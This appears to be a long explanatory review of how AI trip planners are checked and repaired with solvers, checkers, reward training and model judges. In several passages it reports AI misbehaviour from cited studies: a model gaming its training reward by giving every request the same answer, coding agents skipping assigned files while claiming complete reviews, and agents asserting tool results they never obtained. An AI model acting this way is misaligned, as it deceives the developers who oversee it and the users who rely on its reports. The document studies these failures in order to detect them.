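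In a later version, SAS's *Visiting all 30 Major League Baseball Stadiums* (2018), Sertalp Çay had the fan travel only by car and assumed that every game lasted three hours. The quickest tour for 2018 began in San Francisco on 5 June and ended in Seattle on 29 June, after 24 days and 3 hours. Years before the 2025 demonstration, ordinary solvers could find the quickest stadium tour and prove that it was the quickest, given a complete schedule and a table of driving times. The enormous number of possible orders is therefore a poor reason for an agent to guess.

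### Sleep, traffic and extra innings

The 2018 tour meets every constraint that Çay wrote down, but it leaves only a little over three hours a day for sleep, meals and fuel. It covers 22,528 miles in 579 hours. The driving takes about 410 hours at about 55 miles an hour, the average speed implied by Rome2Rio's figures for Boston to Cincinnati, and the games take another 90. The constraints don't include rest, although the cost calculation allows $130 a day for accommodation.

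Two drivers taking turns might manage the tour, and people have completed tours almost as tight. Josh Robbins saw games in all 30 ballparks in 26 days by car in 2008. Ben Blatt, in Slate's *30 Ballparks in 30 Days* (2015), describes covering 22,000 miles with a friend in a month. A solver could easily include 8 hours of rest a day, but somebody has to think of adding it. The same is true of other things people take for granted, such as parking, meals, and whether the driver is old enough to rent a car.

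Wrong travel data can reverse the result of a check. For the drive from Boston to Cincinnati, 1map gives 14 hours 35 minutes, while distancefrom.co's *Boston, Massachusetts to Cincinnati* gives 16 hours 46 minutes. A fan who left the game of 5 August and drove without rest would be 15 minutes early by the first estimate and almost two hours late by the second. Both sites put the distance at about 872 miles, so the difference is in average speed, roughly 60 miles an hour for the first and 52 for the second. When Blatt checked an earlier tour on Google Maps, the best schedule between Chicago and Denver could also change depending on whether he measured to the city centre or to the stadium.

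For this reason, a checker should report the slack for each leg, not just a pass or fail. A 15-hour drive that passes with only 15 minutes to spare should be checked again, especially since OGWiseman's trip through Mexico suggests that AI planners may underestimate driving times.

Even good data can't predict delays. On 6 August 2026, the day after the game in the worked example, Boston's home game went to 13 innings and lasted 4 hours 23 minutes, according to ESPN. A game that long on 19 August would have cut the slack before the next day's game in Cincinnati from 2 hours 39 minutes to 56 minutes, with no rest. Rain can disrupt a schedule more by pushing the end of a game to the next day. According to a photo caption in Dayton Daily News' *Reds will play Red Sox on Opening Day for first time* (2025), the Reds and Red Sox finished a game in Boston on 2 July 2025 that rain had interrupted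 the night before. A fan with a ticket elsewhere on 2 July would have had to choose between seeing the end of that game and going to the next ballpark. Robbins (2013), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, recalls reaching one game with two minutes to spare and advises fans to treat an optimized schedule only as a guideline.

Preferences are harder to test, because a plan can be feasible without being one the traveller would choose. The cheapest tour that SAS found for 2018 is 10,614 miles shorter than the quickest and costs $2,149 less, but it takes four days longer. According to Slate's *Take Me Out to the Ballpark* (2014), Blatt instead defined an "optimal" trip as one that finished in under 30 days while leaving as much time as possible between cities. Howey and colleagues accept that some goals are too ambiguous or changeable for any planning language to express. A fan who asks for a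 relaxed trip would have to say how many hours of driving a day is too many before any of these programs could check a plan against that request.

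## Repairing a plan with checkers and solvers

A checker can detect that a fan will reach Cincinnati 21 minutes after the game starts, but the plan still needs repair. Researchers have automated this repair by pairing a language model with other software, mostly in one of three ways.

| Design | What the language model does | What the other software does | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate and test | Writes and revises the plan | Checks every draft | An approved plan passes every check, but there may never be one |
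| Translate and solve | Turns the request into formal constraints | Finds a plan or proves that none exists | The plan meets the constraints as written |
| Propose and optimise | Drafts a trip that suits the traveller | Reschedules it around opening hours and travel times | The result scores at least as well as the draft |

Some systems combine these designs. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes how the model may both translate the request and draft an itinerary, which a formal tool then adjusts until it is feasible.

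### Generate and test

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models cannot plan by themselves but are useful for suggesting candidate plans. In their LLM-Modulo framework, outside checkers test each candidate and the model revises it. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, applied the idea to TravelPlanner, the benchmark of trips within the United States:

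1. The model receives the request, along with the relevant flights, hotels and restaurants, and writes a plan.
2. A format check confirms that a program can read the plan.
3. Further checks test it against the benchmark's rules. Each failed check returns a short description of the problem.
4. A controller program adds these descriptions to the original request, and the model writes a new plan.
5. The loop ends when a plan passes every check, or after ten rounds.

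On 180 requests, GPT-4-Turbo's final pass rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from zero to 5%. GPT-4-Turbo still had no valid plan for about 143 requests after ten rounds, although every request has at least one solution. Its published delivery rate is 100%, so Gundawar and colleagues apparently counted the last draft as delivered even when it had failed. A travel product would have to withhold failed drafts for the checks to protect its users.

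The checks ensure that an approved plan is correct, but they can't ensure that the model produces one. If only one hotel fits the rules and the model never picks it, more rounds won't help. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results with newer models. GPT-4o rose from 8.3% to 23.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 4.4% to 25.0%.

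One change to the loop raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 21.1% to 36.1% in one experiment. When a check rejected a hotel, for example because it required seven nights and the traveller was staying five, a program deleted that hotel from the data before the next round. This left the model with less searching to do.

The amount of detail in the feedback matters too. On a calendar-scheduling task, GPT-4o-mini did worse when told only that its answer was wrong than when given the full list of faults. Giving it just the first fault worked about as well as the full list.

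Later systems keep the loop but change the model's input. *LLMPC* (2025) lists the unmet constraints after each attempt, and more rounds raised GPT-4o's success on a different trip-planning benchmark from 14.5% to 44.6%. *ATLAS* (2025) gives the planner every earlier failed plan with an explanation of why it failed. It is unclear how much the explanations help. In the calendar test, giving GPT-4o-mini its earlier failures helped, but adding criticisms of them made no significant difference.

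### Translate and solve

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses a solver to search for a plan. The language model first breaks the request into written steps, such as "the first journey is on day 0". It then turns each step into code that fetches data and states a constraint for Z3, a satisfiability solver that handles logic and arithmetic. Z3 either finds values that meet all the constraints or proves that none exist.

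Suppose a fan wants to drive to one game each in Boston, Cincinnati and Houston, and the schedule (invented here) offers two dates for each. If b, c and h are the days of the three games, the constraints are:

- b is 1 or 2
- c is 3 or 6
- h is 4 or 5
- |b − c| ≥ 2, to allow for the drive between Boston and Cincinnati
- |c − h| ≥ 2, for Cincinnati and Houston
- |b − h| ≥ 3, for Boston and Houston

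The solver might start with b = 2. The first drive then rules out c = 3, so c must be 6. The second drive rules out h = 5, so h must be 4. But day 4 is only two days after the Boston game, so b cannot be 2. With b = 1 and c = 3, h = 5 works, which gives games on days 1, 3 and 5. The solver chooses the dates and the order of the cities, whereas the temporal network in the previous section could only test dates that somebody had already chosen.

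With Claude 3 Opus writing the code, this method passed 93.9% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. GPT-4 passed 90.2%, or 97.0% when it first summarised each request in a fixed format. Mistral Large, a weaker model, passed 67.8%. For comparison, Hao and colleagues cite 65% for LLM-Modulo with OpenAI's o1-preview, which passed 10% when it wrote plans directly.

Using the solver takes longer than asking a chatbot, but most of that time is spent writing the code. On the validation requests, a plan cost $0.74 and took about four minutes on average, of which Z3 accounted for only 38 seconds. About 1.3% of requests ran past the solver's 30-minute limit.

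### When no plan exists

Suppose the fan in the example also has to see the last game by day 4. Then Houston has to be on day 4 and Cincinnati on day 3, which leaves one day for a drive that needs two. Four constraints clash:

- the dates in Cincinnati
- the dates in Houston
- the drive between them
- the deadline

This conflicting set is called an unsatisfiable core. Any three of its four requirements can be met together, but not all four. Boston isn't in the set, so changing the date there wouldn't help. The fan can't move the games, but could extend the trip to day 5 or fly from Cincinnati to Houston. If flying cuts the gap to one day, games on days 1, 3 and 4 are possible, as long as the fan doesn't need the car in Houston.

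The solver Z3 can report a set of conflicting constraints, though the set may include some that don't contribute to the conflict. A request can also contain several separate conflicts, so fixing one reveals another. Hao and colleagues wrote 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas, and 27 failed for more than one reason.

In their repair process, the model receives the conflicting set, looks up alternatives and suggests a change, such as a higher budget or a different city. If the user agrees, the model edits the code and the solver runs again. With up to 20 rounds, this made an average of 81.6% of the Christmas requests solvable, and 91.7% of 12 TravelPlanner requests that the researchers had made impossible.

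The users were simulated. One accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget. Real travellers may have several such limits, or may not know their limits until they see a suggestion.

Removing the solver reduced repairs more than withholding the conflicting set from the model. With a limit of ten rounds, the full system repaired 78.6% of the Christmas requests. It repaired 63.7% when the model wasn't given the conflicting set, and 25.2% without the solver. But the version without a solver had to make all its suggestions at once, so part of its lower rate may come from losing the chance to try again.

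### Propose and optimise

A solver needs exact constraints, and a preference like "somewhere quiet" is hard to write as one. Google's trip planner in Search uses a language model to handle such preferences. According to *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (Zhai and Awasthi, 2025), a version of Gemini drafts the trip and gives each activity a suggested duration and level of importance. The system then adds current opening hours and travel times, and searches for substitute activities in case some of the originals don't fit.

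The algorithm first works on single days. For every possible group of activities, up to a maximum size, it finds the best schedule and gives it a score. The score depends mainly on how closely the day resembles the draft and whether it is feasible, and a completely infeasible day scores zero. With 12 candidate activities and at most five a day, there are

12 + 66 + 220 + 495 + 792 = 1,585

possible groups, few enough for a computer to examine all of them.

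The algorithm then has to combine the days without using any activity twice. Finding the best combination is NP-complete, so Google's algorithm looks for a good one instead. It starts from the draft and exchanges activities between pairs of days as long as the total score rises. Suppose three days score 8, 6 and 0, and the third scores 0 because it includes a science museum that is closed by the time the traveller arrives. An exchange that moves the museum to the first morning might change the scores to 7, 6 and 5. The total would rise from 14 to 18, so the algorithm would keep the change.

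This kind of search can stop too early, because reaching a better trip might require two exchanges, the first of which lowers the score. The method as described also doesn't guarantee that every day in the final trip is feasible, because an infeasible day scores zero but isn't ruled out. Starting from a reasonable draft probably makes both problems less common.

The published evaluation consists of two examples. For a weekend of lesser-known New York museums, the full system chose places such as the New York Transit Museum. Without the model's draft, the itinerary included the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim, which the user was trying to avoid. In San Francisco, the model's draft sent the traveller across the city on one day, and the algorithm regrouped the stops. Zhai and Awasthi give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the planner still produces an impossible stop.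 Google's *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search* describes another planning tool, which combines live flight and hotel data with Google Maps details. No success rate seems to be public for that tool either.

*TRIP-PAL* (de la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) had already combined preferences with a stronger guarantee. A language model turns information about the places and the traveller into a formal problem, and an automated planner then finds the feasible trip with the highest total value when there isn't time or money to visit everything.

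### Training on checker results

A developer can also use a checker during training, so that the model learns to write plans that pass. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained two versions of the open model Qwen3 on 180 TravelPlanner requests. For a plan in the required format, the most detailed reward was

reward = c + u + C + U + P

where c and u are the fractions of commonsense rules and user constraints that the plan meets, C and U are 1 if it meets all of them, and P is 1 if the whole plan passes. A plan in the wrong format scores zero. A plan that meets seven of the eight commonsense rules and everything the user asked for scores 0.875 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.875 out of 5. If only P counted, it would score zero.

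The smaller model needed this partial credit. The training method generates eight attempts at each request and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all eight fail and only P counts, they all score zero and the model has nothing to learn from. The smaller model passed no requests before training, and all five of its runs with the pass-only reward collapsed. The larger model learned even with the pass-only reward.

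After longer training with partial credit, the two small models passed 56.4% and 56.9% of the test requests, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5. All three had to search for the data themselves. Much of the gain probably came from learning what this benchmark penalises, because the instructions don't state the commonsense rules. After a shorter run, the smaller model met all of these rules in 69.0% of plans, compared with 23.4% for GPT-5, but it met all the user's constraints in only 46.2%, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5. These results therefore don't show that the small models had become better planners in general.

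A model can also learn to exploit the reward. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), training scores on TravelPlanner rose steadily, but inspection showed that the model was giving every request the same response, which met enough of the easy constraints to earn a high reward. The researchers had been checking the harder constraints only when a plan met all the easy ones. They replaced this rule by pairing each hard constraint with one easy constraint and checking the hard one as soon as the plan met the easy one.

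Other teams have made the reward stricter or more informative. *DeepTravel* (2025) rewards a plan only if the whole itinerary is feasible and agrees with the result of every tool call, though the checker is a language model following human-written rules. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) bases part of the reward on the benchmark's reports of broken rules. It also uses these reports to help separate planners for each day negotiate when a day turns out to be infeasible.

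Training alone does not guarantee that a particular plan will work. The best models from Zhu and colleagues still failed on over 40% of requests, and a traveller would have to check a plan to know whether it was one of the failures.

### What a guarantee covers

A solver's plan is correct only if the constraints and the data are correct. In a sample itinerary published by Hao and colleagues, for example, three people travel from Atlanta to Minnesota and back. On the last day they have lunch in St. Cloud, Minnesota, and return to Atlanta by taxi, a journey of 17 hours 19 minutes. If they left at noon, they would arrive at 6:19 the next morning, Atlanta time, after the trip was supposed to end.

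The code examples in the model's instructions suggest why the solver accepted this. They use the length of a drive as its arrival time, as if every taxi left at midnight, and they allow lunch in the departure city whenever the arrival is after 3 p.m. Under these rules, the taxi arrives at 5:19 p.m., so lunch in St. Cloud is allowed. No constraint ruled out eating there while riding through Tennessee.

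Wrong data can have the same effect. In an example from Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini planned a stay in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, at a "Cozy Brooklyn Room" next to the Pratt Institute in New York. The checks rejected the room because the stay was shorter than the room's minimum number of nights. They didn't flag its location, because TravelPlanner's data puts many New York listings, including this one, in other cities.

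### Translation errors

The model can also misstate the user's request when it writes the constraints. In the TravelPlanner test with Claude 3 Opus, the solver system delivered 954 plans, of which 939 passed. The other 15 met the constraints in the generated code but broke at least one of the benchmark's rules, so the code must have misstated or left out something.

Some mistranslations leave the traveller with no plan. When users asked for "no shared room", Mistral Large wrote code that looked for a room type called "not shared room", which didn't exist. This error caused about half of the model's failures to deliver a plan on the validation requests, even with the fixed-format summary.

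Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) tested translation more broadly in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, using six models on three scheduling tasks and a logic puzzle. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and task, writing code for a solver or a search program worked less well than answering directly. Writing code was consistently worse on trip planning.

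In 80 translations examined by hand, most of the errors in meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as a meeting window that should have run from 9:00 to 18:00 but ended at 16:00. The solver can't flag this error because the wrong hours are also valid input. Sometimes the model worked out an answer itself and wrote it into the program, so the solver had nothing to check.

These results seem to contradict the 93.9% on TravelPlanner because the conditions were very different. Hao and colleagues supplied worked examples and sample code for almost every kind of constraint. Amonkar and colleagues gave one example of the input and output format and deliberately left out specialised systems of that kind. The high pass rate therefore depends on careful preparation for a particular task.

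Asking the model to summarize the request in a fixed format before writing any code raised pass rates on the validation requests by an average of 9.4 percentage points across three models. Returning error messages to the model for up to five revisions removed most crashes and most cases in which the solver found no plan. It didn't help with wrong plans, because they produce no error message. An independent checker could catch some of these plans, provided its constraints don't come from the same faulty translation of the request.

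Free-form requests are much harder to translate. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, compared several systems on requests based on logs from a planning application run by the travel company Trip.com. One set combined real destinations and trip lengths with preferences from a fixed list. The other kept what users had typed. A plan first had to pass checks on its format, including whether names and times were accurate, and then checks on matters such as locations and opening hours. Multiplying the two published pass rates gives the share of plans that passed both:

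| System | Listed preferences | Free-form requests | Seconds per free-form request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 75.6% | 70.4% | 28 |
| GPT-5.4, generate and test | 85.5% | 82.1% | 107 |
| GPT-5.4, solver system from ChinaTravel | 57.2% | 1.8% | 46 |
| Qwen3-14B alone | 35.4% | 34.7% | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on the checks | 80.3% | 70.9% | 14 |

The solver system passed only four of the 219 free-form requests. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the system turning vague wishes into strict constraints. In some cases, it treated words such as "meeting" and "rest" as the names of places to visit, which is a new way to create an impossible stop.

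Generate and test did best but took almost four times as long as GPT-5.4 alone. Trip.com now uses the trained Qwen model for every request in the application. The company trained the model only on checks with fixed rules, not on ratings from another language model, to make the reward harder to exploit. The training result comes from a single run by the company that uses the model, so an independent test would be useful.

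### New tasks

Critics object that hand-built checkers and solvers don't transfer to new tasks. *CRAFT* (2026) argues that when a model only translates requests, the software behind it is still limited to a fixed set of constraints. Users can then phrase a request in any way, but the software can't handle constraints its developers didn't plan for.

Hao and colleagues tested this by giving their system one travel example and a short description of each of four new tasks, such as finding the shortest tour of ten cities. The system found the best answer in 92%, 92%, 100% and 72% of cases. These are textbook problems with every rule stated, so they are easier to translate than a holiday request. *LLMAP* (2025) applied the same approach to errand routes and found that it ignored trade-offs between the user's goals. Adding a target for the number of errands completed made the constraints conflict,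 and the resulting routes broke rules about the order of errands.

A language model may also be able to write the checker. GPT-4-Turbo wrote code for eight of TravelPlanner's checks from a description of the data, and Gundawar and colleagues found that the code needed only small corrections. They knew what to correct because the benchmark already had working versions of those checks. A new task would have no existing checks to compare the code with, and someone would still have to think of each rule.

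Even a correct checker is of limited use if the model is poor at the task. Kambhampati and colleagues report that up to 15 rounds of feedback raised the success rate to 82% on a standard block-stacking problem. When they disguised the same problem with unfamiliar names, the success rate was about 10%.

For a travel company, poor transfer may not matter much, since the same opening hours and train times apply to thousands of customers. But new constraints also come up within travel. Qu and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 requests and found that 38.3% were free-form, including themed trips such as a Harry Potter trail. A program can check that every stop on the trail exists and is open, but it can't easily check whether the stops relate to Harry Potter, so the researchers used a language model to judge that.

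## Using language models to check plans

Besides judging whether stops fit a theme, language models can check a plan's facts and timetable. There are five common set-ups:

- A model rereads its own plan and looks for mistakes, which researchers call self-critique.
- A second model judges the plan.
- The model produces several plans, and a program compares them.
- A vision model, which accepts images as input, inspects the map.
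- A model or a program audits the agent's record of its tool calls, comparing each stop with the results the agent received.

### Self-critique

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so many researchers expected self-critique to work. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested it with GPT-4 on four sets of 100 problems. One set was Game of 24, in which the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Another was graph colouring, in which it has to colour the points of a network so that no two joined points have the same colour. The third used the block-stacking problem Blocksworld, and the fourth used a version of Blocksworld with disguised names.

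GPT-4 wrote an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as the judge in other runs. A sound checker is an ordinary program that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. In the runs shown in the table, it reported the first error it found to GPT-4.

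| Task | First answer right | After self-critique | With sound checker | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Self-critique helped on one task and hurt on three. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers and went on to write worse ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every answer would have been right 76.4% of the time, because 382 of the 500 answers were wrong.

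The content of the criticism mattered little. When GPT-4 answered each question up to 25 times without feedback, and the sound checker picked out any correct answer, it solved 42%, 44%, 72% and 14% of the questions in the four sets.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and self-critique has performed better in later work. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used it to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict. With a sound checker in the same loop, the success rate was 91.5%.

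Much of the difference came from instructions that told the model to copy out each action's preconditions, decide whether they held, and write down the new state, roughly as the plan validator VAL does in code. On a harder set of block problems, these instructions raised success from 55.7% to 79.5%. A prompt that just asked for a careful, reasoned evaluation raised it only from 56.1% to 57.5%.

I would not carry the 89.3% over to travel.

 

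Blocksworld comes with a complete list of rules, but a travel plan doesn't include the driving time to Cincinnati or the museum's closing day, and a model can't find these facts by rereading its own text. Most of the remaining errors were bad plans that the model accepted, which is worse for a traveller than rejecting a good one. Bohnet and colleagues used models from October 2024, so their results don't show what the reasoning models of 2026 can do.

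### How many flags are real

A model judge has the same trouble with false alarms as a place lookup. Suppose again that 2% of stops are wrong and that the judge, like the lookup, catches 90% of those, but that it flags 5% of the good ones instead of 3%. In 1,000 stops, it flags 18 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 good ones. The share of its flags that are real errors is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

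For half of the flags to be real, the judge could flag no more than about 1.8% of good stops.

A 30-stop tour would get two flags on average. If errors are independent, one tour in eight would get none. An agent that replaced every flagged stop would throw out almost three good stops for each bad one.

Of the 933 stops without a flag, only 2 are wrong, or about 0.2%, compared with 2% of all stops before the check.

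A second check of the flagged stops helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the judge's. Of the 67 flagged stops, the place lookup would reject about 16 wrong ones and one or two good ones, so roughly 92% of the stops that fail both checks would be wrong. If the second check is the same model repeating its first verdict, the share stays at 27%.

### Agreement between samples and between models

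Comparing samples works well when a model is guessing. Suppose a developer asks for a guesthouse's address 15 times, and the model's most common wrong answer comes up 30% of the time. The chance that all 15 samples give that answer is 0.3¹⁵, or about one in 70 million. But if the model learned a wrong address and produces it 99% of the time, the chance is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86%. A model trained on text from before the Athletics left Oakland could likewise send the traveller to the Coliseum in every sample.

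Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took each model's most likely answer to trivia and science questions, drew 15 more samples, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about the same number of self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

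The paper also tests a detector that treats a wide spread of answers as a warning sign. Its score is the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent errors.

A different model may not have learned the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

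Panels of judges give a gloomier picture. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 2.18 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

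Kohli counts a verdict as wrong when it differs from the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences they judged are ambiguous. Judges may share fewer errors on travel facts, since a fact such as a ballpark's address is unambiguous. The 9.6% figure tentatively supports this.

Using models from several companies to check a plan may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between Gemini models. Adding five open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the most independent panel was not always the most accurate.

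Shared errors also make repeated checks less effective than independent ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives pⁿ as the probability that n independent checks all accept a wrong answer when each accepts it with probability p. If three independent judges each miss 10% of wrong stops, only 0.1% of wrong stops will get past all three. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from an error that all three judges share, at least 8% will get past them. If one objection is enough to flag a stop, three independent judges that each wrongly flag 5% of good stops will together flag about 14% of them.

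### Judges with tools

Judges that only read an answer often accept wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some judges accept a lone symbol or the stock opening of an explanation in place of an answer. Llama-3-70B did so 80.6% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, and o1, an early reasoning model, 6.0%. In another test, one specialised scoring model showed the opposite tendency, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

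*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) reports that language-model judges caught a high share of the errors in household-task plans using plain-language criticism alone. A judge can find a missing or redundant step by reading the plan, but to catch a wrong closing time in a travel plan, it needs tools to look up the correct one.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes one design in which a second run of the agent receives the first answer as an untrusted claim and must check it against the source data. Seeing the first answer can focus the check, but it can also bias the second run toward the same conclusion. For a ballpark tour, a developer could avoid this bias by giving the second run only the club and the date, then comparing the venue it finds with the one in the itinerary.

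A judge that reads the same tool output as the agent can also make the same mistake. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) compared 40 tool outputs written to omit an important disclosure with 40 clear versions. One archive search returned "Found 20 document(s)", which could mean 20 in total or just the first page. In most cases, judges reversed their verdicts when given the clear version. A schedule tool that stops after 20 games without indicating that there are more could likewise mislead an agent and its judge about a game later in the month.

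Plausible errors are harder to notice than explicit ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, in which agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. It also cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An agent's statement that it has checked a plan is therefore weak evidence that it did.

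### Tracing each stop to its source

To audit a plan, the auditor splits it into single claims, searches the agent's record for the tool result behind each claim, and compares the two. The table shows an example audit that uses an invented record for a ballpark tour.

| Claim in the plan | What the record contains | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Daikin Park is at 501 Crawford Street | A place search with the same name and address | Supported |
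| The Houston marker belongs at 25.76, −95.36 | A geocoding result of 29.76, −95.36 | Contradicted, because a digit changed |
| The guesthouse is at 12 Harbor Road | No result with this name or address | No source |
| "I checked all driving times" | No call to the routing tool | Check claimed but never run |

Ordinary code can do most of the checking. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) ties each claim to a place in the record and runs a mechanical check first where one applies. For example, it searches all the recorded calls to establish that the agent never called a tool. It rejects a claim that fails the check, but confirms one that passes only if the claim states exactly what the check tested. A routing call in the record proves that the agent requested a driving time, but not that the plan allows for it. A language model handles claims that need interpretation.

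*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simpler rule to find invented tool use. It marks a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer asserts a result from a tool. Refusals and statements of intent don't count as fabrication. The researchers compared the rule with two model judges on 734 wrong answers from runs without a tool call, but they call the comparison provisional because they don't yet have human labels.

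A stop without a source is unverified and should be looked up, but it isn't necessarily wrong, since a model can recall Fenway Park's address correctly. An audit can also pass a false stop because it has a source. If an agent had found the Weldborough hot springs in the Tasmania Tours article, the audit would have traced the stop to a real search result and accepted it.

Some claims cannot be checked with any available tool. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that trading agents sent most emails containing factual claims without first checking those claims. The agents could have looked up payments, but for transfers of goods their tools showed only current stock levels, which could expose just 4 of 70 false claims. Similarly, a travel agent's claim that a hotel has agreed to a late arrival cannot be checked unless the record includes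 the hotel's reply.

Outsiders can't audit OpenAI's stadium map in this way, because no record of the agent's tool calls is public.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Benchmarks of agent hallucination test the harder parts of an audit, where a model has to interpret the record. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between actions that conflict with the user's instructions, with the agent's own history, and with what is on the screen. In one case, an agent tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but the page stayed on Mike Chen's chat. The agent acted as if the page had changed and sent Mark's information to Mike.

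Because agents rarely repeat a run exactly, the researchers froze each run just before the risky decision and asked different models for the next action. The models hallucinated in 26% to 44% of all snapshots, and in 35% to 65% of those with an impossible goal. The snapshots come from situations chosen to provoke errors, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't represent everyday use.

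The language model o4-mini scored the actions. It agreed with human labels on 75.6% of a sample of 160. Its verdicts were also rather unstable, matching its earlier ones 84.9% and 81.9% of the time in two reruns with more randomness in its output.

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find where an error began. They collected 693 records from seven agent systems, 443 of which had a hallucinated result. Human annotators marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the final answer right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found that step 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

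Errors in using tools, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were the hardest, and the best model on them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 19.4%. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% overall when it read the record one step at a time, but used over three times as many tokens. The test is harder than ordinary auditing because Liu and colleagues removed every record on which four model judges fully agreed. People also found it difficult, and initially agreed on the faulty step in only 77.9% of cases.

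Newer methods follow the dependencies between steps, for example from a wrong coordinate back to the call that produced it. *FALAT* (2026) found the exact faulty step in 46.0% of one set of machine-generated records and 29.1% of a hand-crafted set. Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model without such a method, found it in 38.8% and 18.9%. *DeFA* (2026) reports finding it in 52.7% of records on the Who&When benchmark and 80.3% on the Pro benchmark, but in only 17.2% of the longest Who&When records, which have 33 to 130 steps. The drop on long records matters for travel because GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per task on DeepPlanning.

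High scores on such tests need to be compared with the score of a trivial rule. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on one set of retail tasks.

A developer can withhold a bad plan without finding the faulty step, because a mismatch between the final coordinates and the geocoder's result is enough reason to reject the plan. Finding the step is useful for repairing the agent afterwards.

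### Looking at the map

Liu and colleagues used only text records, so their study doesn't measure whether a vision model can spot a misplaced marker, and neither do the other benchmarks above. A marker in open water should be among the easier errors to spot. Small errors don't show up on a national map. On a map of the contiguous United States 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel is about 4.5 km across, so the Texas Rangers' old and new ballparks would share a pixel.

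If the map comes from coordinates, a land-boundary test takes less computation and is more precise than a vision model. The vision model is more useful when an image generator drew the map, since there may be no coordinates to test. It can also compare the picture with the written plan and detect a missing stop or a garbled label.

### Judging what no rule covers

Model judges are easiest to justify for requirements that travellers seldom write down. *TripTailor* (2025) uses a model to rate the variety and depth of the activities, whether the pace suits the traveller, and whether the trip justifies its cost. A program can count the museums in a plan, but it can't easily detect that five in one day is too many for a family with a toddler.

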